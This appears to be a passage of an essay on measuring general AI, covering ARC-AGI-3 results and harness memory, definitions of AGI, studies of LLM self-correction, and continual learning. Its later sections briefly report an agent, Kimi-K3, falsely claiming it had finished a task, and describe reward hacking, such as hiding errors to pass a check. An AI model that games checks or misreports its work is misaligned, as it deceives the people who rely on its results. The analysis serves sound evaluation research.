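Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that completes the first four levels using twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25% of 10/15, or about 17%, for the game. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average across all games.

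A single percentage therefore combines how much a system finished with how efficiently it did so. A system that completes every game in twice as many actions as people need gets 25%, and so does one that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and fails the rest completely. Anyone applying the okay-everywhere bar needs to know which kind of system earned the score.

The score counts only actions taken in the game, so a model can reason for an hour or simulate thousands of moves internally without penalty. That makes sense if the question is how much information a system needs from the world, but it leaves out the considerable expense of running the model. The September test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described below cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. The human players got through about nine games per session, at under $20 per game.

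### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any commercial model, 0.50%. The next generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers the foundation's analysis of 160 games played by these two models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

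In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter". Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a system that beat the baseline on nearly every level could not have scored only 62.7%.

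ARC Prize scheduled its annual results for 4 December. Faisal reports that by then GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results table also lists the 100% score, but it gives one figure for each model and doesn't name the harness, so the later Standard scores come only from Faisal's report.

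| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness, or the official setup before it | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

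The research group Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but a judge should treat it differently because the competitors knew which test they were entering and designed their systems for it. The systems still had to work out private games, but their makers had prepared them for games of that kind.

### Is the harness's memory part of the system?

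Astra's two scores come from the same model, and the 37-point gap between them comes mostly from what each harness keeps from earlier moves. Every move is a separate request to the model. The harness sends the current screen and some record of what happened before, and the model reasons privately before replying with an action. The information available to the model at move 50 therefore depends on what the harness kept from the first 49.

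According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and summarises the record when it gets too long. A person playing under the Standard rules would forget everything after each move except what she had written in a notebook, while under the Provider Adapter she would keep her train of thought.

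OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

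According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that its official scores use one standard method, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Fairness between models matters here because many headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

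But the standard method is less fair as a comparison with people. The human players remembered what they had tried and why, and nobody would test an employee without that memory. A model without its earlier reasoning is therefore taking a harder test than the human players did.

The foundation is more concerned that a harness can contain human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University whose designers had worked with three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a second game. The designers had evidently found a strategy that suited only some games, so they had done part of the adapting for the model.

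The Provider Adapter doesn't seem to work like that. TNW notes that it relies on documented features that are open to any developer and not specific to games. TNW still objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. That is true for customers who connect the model to their own software. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use the same two settings, so most of its users get the assembled system.

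For the two-part definition, a harness's memory should count as part of the system if it existed before anyone knew the task and no person decides what goes into it. The Provider Adapter meets both conditions. The line about date formats that the bookkeeper adds to a model's instructions does not, because she noticed the problem and chose the remedy. By this rule, Astra's score for adaptation in these games is 99.9%.

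The Standard score still gives useful information about how well a model decides what to write down. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory, along with exploration and planning, among the abilities the games would test, and a harness that supplies memory makes that part easier. Someone who plans to run Astra with very simple software should expect results closer to 62.7%.

One result in TNW's article suggests that memory matters more here than careful thought about each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit must have come from how it keeps the game's history. This memory only has to last for one game, though, so the result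 doesn't show whether a system would still have the lesson a week later.

### Why a perfect score doesn't show AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It did not conclude that Astra had this ability. TNW quotes the foundation as saying it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

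Lukas Donkers, who designed some of the games, explained the logic in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* before any model came close. He says that a solved benchmark wouldn't mean we have AGI, but an unsolved one lets us be very confident that we don't. The foundation describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, and it expects to build a new test each time that gap closes on the old one.

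That is reasonable if each test supports only a limited conclusion, though it can look like moving the goalposts. The first half of Donkers's claim is easy to defend. In the games, nothing changes while the player is thinking, the only possible actions are pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a square, and there is always a way to win. The median successful human attempt took 8.1 minutes. A dispute between two tenants has none of these features, and a system could play every game perfectly and still be unable to handle such a dispute.

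The second half, that failure shows a lack of ability, is less secure. Sol's low score in July was partly due to the setup, so failure is evidence of this only if the system could use its ordinary memory. More than half of the human attempts on even the easier public games also failed, so if failure showed a lack of general intelligence, most of the people in the study would lack it too. The test is better suited to asking whether AI can do what groups of people can do than to judging one mind.

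Another old problem is that a model's skill may come from prior practice rather than adaptability. The score counts actions within a game but not earlier practice, and developers had known the format since the foundation released previews in July 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, built by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

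Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having trained on games of this genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both could be right, and a few puzzles aren't enough to settle the question. The results are also for Opus 5, not Astra, which scored much higher.

Still, Astra's result is good evidence of adaptation within small, self-contained worlds. It solved private games that were deliberately designed to be unlike the public ones, and it used fewer actions than people who also solved them. Anyone who attributes this to practice should describe a new kind of game that Astra would fail at, so that someone could build it and test the claim. Faisal says the foundation plans to release its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant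 to test an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that efforts to define AGI start from a mistaken view of people, because human intelligence is not general. They say evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as moving about and planning, and we overlook other abilities because we lack them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary chess software beats him easily, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is just less bad than other people.

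One proposal would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also handle tasks that we can't. It divides definitions into those based on what a system can already do and those based on what it can learn to do, and favors the second kind because it has an obvious measure, how quickly the system adapts to new tasks.

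Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that within the limits of a human lifespan and memory, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

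They are right about that fraction, but it matters less than they suggest. "General" doesn't have to mean "able to do everything", just as a general store doesn't sell everything. Once a judge has limited S to tasks that an ordinary person could learn, "general" means covering that range, whether or not humans are general in some absolute sense. SAI has to be broad too, because a system that can learn to beat people at anything important is hard to call a specialist. It could specialize in whatever field it was given, which is close to what Hassabis means by general.

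The proposal to measure learning speed is more useful, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and that choice can change which system ranks as faster. For example, system A might learn nine tasks in an hour each and a tenth in 100 hours, while system B takes 10 hours to learn each of the ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10.9 hours | 10 hours |
| Average speed, in tasks per hour | 0.90 | 0.10 |
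| Average time without the tenth task | 1 hour | 10 hours |

On the same ten tasks, B has a slightly better average time, but A's average speed is nine times B's. If A never learned the tenth task, its average time would be infinite, but its average speed would still be about 0.90. Averaging speeds hides a failure, as averaging test scores does. Without the tenth task, A is clearly better by either method.

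Goldfeder and colleagues limit the range to "important" tasks, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important. They criticise definitions based on performance because a tester would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks. A test of adaptation has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because a task stops being new once developers have seen it. ARC-AGI-3, which measures something close to speed of adaptation, was nearly exhausted within six months.

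A measure of learning speed also has to account for what the system already knew and specify a unit. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, so a system that starts out knowing most of the answer gets less credit than it would if only speed were measured. The unit matters because a model may learn a game in fewer actions than a person but cost far more money to do it.

SAI also requires more than the two-part definition does. A system that could learn any office job in a week and do it about as well as the average clerk would not qualify, because it would not exceed human performance. It would still be very useful to an employer whose work changes unpredictably.

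That employer can set a deadline for each task, based on how long a new employee would take, instead of relying on an average speed. She then checks whether the system's work is acceptable by the deadline. If she allows 40 hours, B passes on all ten tasks and A fails on one, however quickly it learned the others. To prevent earlier practice from affecting the result, she can invent a procedure, such as a new way of coding invoices with several odd exceptions. She can then give the system and a new clerk the same examples and corrections, and count how many each needs before the work is good enough to send out.

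## Testing whether a system corrects its errors during a task

The two-part definition asks for a system that learns from its *own* mistakes, so the system must be able to find them, preferably before the task is over. The letting agent who goes away for a week, unlike the employer who counts how many corrections a system needs, won't be there to supply them.

### Four steps in correcting an error

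The model that read an invoice's due date of 04/05 as 5 April had to do four things to correct itself:

1. notice that something was wrong, since the payment fell due before the goods arrived;
2. find where the error was, which was in the date and not the delivery record;
3. change its approach, by reading this supplier's dates with the day first;
4. check that the new date, 4 May, fitted everything else it knew.

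*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured some of these steps separately in older models. A version of Claude detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them. A corrected answer therefore doesn't prove that the model detected its mistake, since it may have simply solved the problem afresh. When the researchers gave Claude its own guesses about where its errors were, its correction rate fell to 12.8%, perhaps because the guesses were often wrong.

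A system gets external feedback when its environment reveals an error, as when a program crashes, a player loses a game, or a block in an ARC-AGI-3 game fails to move. If the system enters a wrong date in a ledger, nothing reveals the error until a supplier complains, so it has to rely on internal feedback, its own judgement of its work. Researchers call correction without outside help "intrinsic" self-correction. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test where agents try to survive in a simulated world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when no error message prompted them, and tended to forget small steps at the end of a long job.

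### Counting what a review changes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then reviews all its answers, corrects 10 of the wrong ones and changes 6 of the right ones to wrong answers. Its score rises by 4, to 64, but counting only the corrections would put the gain at 10.

Whether a review helps also depends on how good the first answers were. This model repairs 25% of its wrong answers (10 of 40) and spoils 10% of its right ones (6 of 60). If p is the share of first answers that are right, f the repair rate and b the spoiling rate, then

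net gain = (1 − p) × f − p × b

With the same two rates, a model that starts with 90 right answers out of 100 would correct 25% of its wrong answers (f) and spoil 10% of its right ones (b). It would gain 2.5 right answers and lose 9, so its score would fall to 83.5. Reviewing raises the score only if the initial share of right answers (p) is below f/(f + b), which here is about 71%.

A gain of 4 could also be luck. The review changed the result on 16 questions, 10 of them for the better, and a fair coin tossed 16 times comes up heads at least 10 times about 23% of the time.

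The review also costs money, because the model writes an answer, a criticism and a new answer for each question instead of just one answer. For a similar price, it could have answered each question three times independently and taken the majority answer. If that gets 66 right, the review was a poor use of the money even though it improved the score.

### The gains of 2023 and where they came from

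Two papers from March 2023 made self-correction look promising. One of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), had a single model write a draft, then criticise and rewrite it up to four times. Across seven tasks, the final versions beat the first drafts by about 20 percentage points on average. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45.

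Mathematics was the exception, with gains of at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the model had been failing to notice errors it could correct.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) let an agent attempt the same task several times. After each failure, the agent wrote a short note about what had gone wrong, and the software added the note to its context for the next attempt. On 134 household tasks in a text-based game, the agent reflected when it met a simple condition, such as having repeated an action more than three times with the same result, and it eventually completed 130. On a set of factual questions, the software compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right. For programming,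 the agent wrote its own tests and solved 91% of a standard set of problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

Seven months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much such results could depend on outside help. They first repeated a procedure in which software compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched. They then removed the correct answers, so the model had to decide whether to change its answer. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions.

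| Model and questions | First answer | Review guided by correct answers | Two rounds of unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The guided review stopped once an answer was right, so it could never spoil a correct one. It also revealed when an answer was wrong, which let the model rule out one of the five options in each common-sense question. A model that started at 75.8% and then guessed up to twice among the remaining four options on each question it missed would reach about 87.9%, which is most of GPT-3.5's improvement. When the review didn't use the correct answers, the request to look for problems seems to have pushed GPT-3.5 towards other plausible-sounding options.

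Huang and colleagues also compared methods that used the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses per question and got 83.0% of the school mathematics problems right. A majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2%. Huang and colleagues attributed the large gain on the 30-concept sentences to the original first prompt, which had not made the requirements clear enough. With a better prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

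These results mean that a claimed improvement is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain who knew the correct answers and what the same effort would have achieved without a review. The results come from models that are now old, and they don't show that self-correction is impossible.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training may teach a model to correct its errors where asking it to check its work isn't enough. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) includes a test of Gemini 1.5 Flash without this training. The model made two attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems and was told before the second that there might be an error in the first. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it corrected 4.6% of all answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

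Training on examples of successful corrections didn't help much. Models trained this way learned mostly to leave their answers unchanged. Models that learned to fix a stored set of mistakes got worse at fixing the new mistakes they made as training changed them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, had a similar outcome. A model can earn the reward for a correct second answer by improving its first answer and then repeating it, so it doesn't need to learn correction at all. The researchers therefore added a bonus to the second attempt:

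bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second attempts, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The model gains α for correcting a wrong answer, loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and gets no bonus for repeating its answer. An earlier stage of training kept the model's first attempts close to the original model's, so that it had mistakes to practise correcting.

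The trained model answered 60.0% of problems correctly at first and 64.4% after revision. Revision corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of problems and spoiled right ones on only 1.4%, so much of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Revision also helped when the number of solutions was held at 32 per problem. Accuracy rose 7.4% with 32 independent attempts and a vote, and 10.5% with 16 attempts followed by one revision each.

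### Models that write "wait"

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to have learned this habit with much less encouragement. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that an early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. During training it began to reconsider what it had already written, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

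Much of this reconsideration changed nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined several reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and found that the checks they made after proposing an answer mostly confirmed it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that R1's final checks corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format. Both papers cover only checks made after a first answer. A model may still catch errors while working toward that answer, where they are harder to count.

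Format fixes can easily look like real corrections. If a marking program expects "42" and the model writes "forty-two", the answer is marked wrong, and changing it to digits during a review then counts as a correction. When *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated format changes from content changes, mostly in small and medium-sized models, most of the large apparent gains disappeared.

It is also hard to tell whether a model misses an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user writes that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the text makes it look as if the model itself has just written this, and the model continues from there. Tsui defined a "blind spot":

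blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own text) / (success with the error in the user's text)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's text and 28% of the time when the error is in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average blind spot for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models could correct many of the errors when they came from the user, but failed to correct them in their own text.

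Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui found that common training conversations contained almost no examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training one model on 5,306 texts rich in such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many more of these examples, had little or no blind spot.

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, and Tsui warns that it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. He also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as if the user had made them. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so they had enough knowledge to catch at least that share in their own work. For the rest, the test can't show whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

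### Answers that are easy to check

By 2026 newer models could gain from unaided review on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and counted both the wrong answers that were corrected and the right answers that were made wrong. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model must mark each statement in a list true or false so that every condition is met. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The other rows here show results on multiple-choice questions. Figures are percentages of all answers.

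| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzle | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning questions | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzle | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 could check its answer against each condition. On the hard questions it had nothing comparable to check against, and its reviews made slightly more answers wrong than they corrected. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the reviews with independent attempts that used the same amount of compute, so even the puzzle results may exaggerate the value of reviewing.

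Ease of checking might also explain why studies disagree about whether models favour their own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models judging answers about medical images favoured their own, especially when those answers were wrong. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), where software could check whether a text followed its instructions, models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written the drafts.

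### Long jobs with hidden errors

Most office errors are more like a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which several later steps rely on, than like a mistake in a logic puzzle. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 619 failed attempts by six AI agents at long computer tasks. In one, a user wanted his usual order from a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and at step 43 falsely reported that it had finished. Half of the errors stayed hidden for 17 steps or more. Most involved bad planning or misreading the situation, rather than clicking in the wrong place.

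The researchers restored each failed job to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error. The agent that had made the error then continued from there, with a record of its earlier steps but no warning. This table gives the range of results across the restarting points for three of the most capable agents. The last column comes from the shorter jobs that the researchers combined to make the long ones.

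| Agent | Recognised a problem | Completed the job in at least one of three runs | Completed the shorter jobs from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16–32% | 19–26% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19–44% | 0–8% | 69% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8–19% | 7–23% | 67% |

Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% versus 12.2%). Agents often identified a problem but then repaired only some of the damage, or none of it. So they had trouble with the third and fourth steps as well as the first.

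These figures don't show how often the agents correct their errors in general, because the test includes only errors that an agent had already failed to undo once. Hu and colleagues also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models may do much better. Still, the results give good reason not to assume that a system that scores well on fresh tasks can also rescue a task that has gone wrong.

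Training also seems to improve recovery. After Hu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of recovery, it recognised 35.2% of its inherited errors, up from 19.9%. The same amount of training on successful work raised the share only to 23.6%.

### Running the test in an office

An employer could prepare 100 half-finished sets of accounts and plant one error in each of 50. The other 50 are correct, so a system that always reports an error will spoil correct work and lose marks. She would not hint to the system that anything might be wrong. For each set, she would record whether the system flagged a problem, found the right entry, and corrected everything that depended on that entry. She should also include errors from the system's own past work, because planted errors may be easier to spot. An experienced clerk should take the same test, since people overlook their own mistakes too.

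As a comparison, the tester could have the system redo the same accounts from the beginning on the same budget. If starting again works better than looking for the error, it is a good way to deal with mistakes in a spreadsheet. But starting again doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone to the wrong account, so some test jobs should include actions that the system can't simply repeat.

### What counts as a mistake

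These tests assume that somebody can say what counts as a mistake. A date is wrong if it differs from the one the supplier meant, and the model needs outside information to check that. If the employer checks only that the accounts balance, a system could pass by entering every unexplained difference under "miscellaneous". A system that learned from this check would get better at hiding errors.

Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The model that Kumar and colleagues trained with ordinary rewards is a mild example. They wanted it to learn to correct its mistakes, but it could earn the reward by improving its first answer and hardly changing it afterwards. This made it better at mathematics, but the reward was a poor measure of self-correction.

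A faulty scorer can also mark good work as a mistake. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT 5.5 officially scored 45.1% on the shorter computer jobs under a scoring system that relied on screenshots. But it often works by typing commands, which leave few screenshots. It scored 85.0% when the judge could also read the commands and their results. Part of the difference may come from counting a job as done if any of three runs succeeded. Even so, learning from the first judge's scores could have led a model to take more screenshots, whether or not that improved its work.

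Tests that a system writes for itself can miss its errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that tests from the same source as the code share its assumptions, so they confirm that the program does what its author expected. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs for engineering calculations that had failed an independent evaluation despite checks by the agents that wrote them. Some agents had never tested the relevant shapes or loads, and others had relied on general checks that a wrong answer could pass.

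A second model is only a partial remedy. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a finding that, on one leaderboard, when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give about 33% on questions with four options. The larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

The best standard is therefore one that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a proof checker for mathematics or the supplier's own statement for invoices. Where no such standard exists, as with a tactful letter to a tenant, someone has to decide what a good result would be. The employer can do this before the test and hide her marking scheme from the system, but she should expect the system to learn whatever her marks reward, even by accident.

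## Testing whether a system keeps what an error taught it

The second half of the two-part definition requires an AI system to keep what it learns from its mistakes. If a clerk notices on Monday that she has misread a supplier's dates, her employer expects her to correct the entry and to read that supplier's dates correctly on Tuesday and three months later. Lasting learning, which researchers usually call continual learning, means keeping what was learned in one task for use in later tasks without losing earlier abilities.

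### Context, notes and weights

The model that misread an invoice's due date could keep the lesson in its context, in notes its harness stored, or in its weights.

A lesson kept in the context affects later answers because the model produces each answer from all the text there, including the earlier correction. The lesson is lost when the session ends, and parts of it may be lost sooner, since a harness often replaces older text in a long context with a summary.

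The harness can carry the lesson over to a later session by having the model write it down. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) includes an instruction for this. After a failed task, the model receives the original request, a record of what it did and its own explanation of the failure. It must reflect on what went wrong and write at most three lessons, each with a title, a description of when to use it and one to three sentences of advice. A harness can store these lessons and add the relevant ones to the context of a later task.

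Any of these steps can fail. The model may misidentify why it failed, or the harness may not retrieve an old note that is relevant to a new task. This instruction also forbids names and specific values so that the lessons apply widely. A note about the invoice therefore couldn't include the name of the supplier who writes the day first. It could only contain general advice to check date formats, and the model would have to work out that supplier's format again every time.

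Changing the weights takes more work. The developer turns the error into training examples, such as the text of the invoice paired with the correct date. A training program calculates which small changes to the weights would make the correct answer more likely, applies them, and repeats this over many examples. Afterwards the model reads the date correctly without a note in its context. But the lesson is no longer stored separately, so nobody can simply delete it if the supplier changes its invoices. The training may also make the model worse at other tasks.

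### Catastrophic forgetting

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, traces this last problem to 1989 research by McCloskey and Cohen. They showed that training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from an earlier one, because the network uses the same weights for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model decides how to read a date by calculating

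score = w₁ × (date has slashes) + w₂ × (supplier is American)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A positive score means the day comes first, and a negative score means the month does. Both weights start at 0.

The first round of training uses only American invoices with slashes, for which the score should be −1. Both weights count equally on these invoices, so training moves them equally, to −0.5 each. The second round uses only British invoices with slashes, for which the score should be 1. Only w₁ counts on these, so it rises to 1 while w₂ stays at −0.5. An American invoice now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model puts the day first and has lost the American format it learned in the first round.

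The model could have learned both lessons, since w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2 give the right score in both cases. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of invoice would have found those weights. Mixing in old examples is one of the standard remedies for forgetting. Others discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or add new weights for the new task and keep the old ones fixed.

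A large language model has billions of weights, and its developer can't easily tell which abilities an update has damaged. Each new version therefore needs testing before release, which is a good reason to keep the weights fixed while customers are using the model. Many customers also share one set of weights. If the model updated them during use, something it learned from one firm's ledger could turn up in another firm's, and a customer who entered false corrections could make the model worse for everyone.

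### Is lasting learning the missing piece?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that companies get so little ordinary work out of language models mainly because the models don't improve with practice. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. After he rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one got better, but the improvement was lost by the end of the session.

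He compared writing prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. The forum post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces a further argument he made that December. AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach their models to use web browsers and Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. The first claim is weak, because people who learn on the job still benefit from courses.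 The second is stronger, because people don't have to practice every program they might use before they start work.

Silver and Sutton (2025), both reinforcement learning researchers, make a related case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect AI to run out of useful human data and to learn mostly from the results of its own actions. Language models have mainly worked in short episodes, carrying over little or nothing from one to the next, while an animal's experience continues for years. They propose a health assistant that would follow someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice. It would learn from measurements like resting heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of the advice, because an expert who judges advice before anyone has tried it may reject an idea better than her own.

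Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof is impressive, but its mistakes are easy to learn from because a proof checker can reliably detect an invalid proof, whereas a letting agent may not find out for a year that a letter annoyed a tenant.

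A stronger version of this view is that no number of fixed skills amounts to general intelligence. This fits Xu's axiom that whatever cannot learn is not intelligent. But a person with amnesia who can't form new memories may still reason well about an unfamiliar problem, and most people would still call her intelligent. The claim is more convincing when applied to work, because she would need someone to brief her every morning, and so would a model that forgets. The two-part definition excludes such a model, whether or not we call it intelligent, because it explicitly requires learning from mistakes.

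Keeping a lesson is also different from learning it quickly. A system that needed 5,000 corrections to learn one date format would be useless to the importer, even if it never forgot anything.

### Could notes or new versions do the same job?

One reply to Patel is that a model with a long context and good notes can behave exactly as if it had learned. Silver and Sutton allow for this in a footnote, where they say that an agent may adapt by any means, including changes to its weights or feedback in its context. Either is acceptable under the two-part definition, as long as no person decides what goes into the notes.

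Patel objects that much of what people learn at work is lost when it is put into words. Even in programming, where most things are already text, he found that Anthropic's Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement. Keeping the whole record avoids this only until the context is full. If the context holds 500,000 words and each day's work adds 20,000, that takes 25 working days, whereas Patel's editors kept improving for months.

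Another reply is that a developer's successive models can learn even if no single copy does. An author of *AI 2027* told Patel that, in that scenario, the developer gets to continuous learning by training its models further every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real jobs. He gave even odds that flexible learning would arrive by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

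Whether this would satisfy the two-part definition depends on who does the learning. If engineers read the complaints and choose the training data, they have fixed the system. If an automatic process collects the errors, trains the model on them and tests the result, it seems fair to count the process and the model together as one system that learns from its mistakes. But this system would be much better at learning lessons that many customers need than facts about one importer's supplier. The importer might not let the developer train on its ledger, and in any case it would have to put up with the error until the next version.

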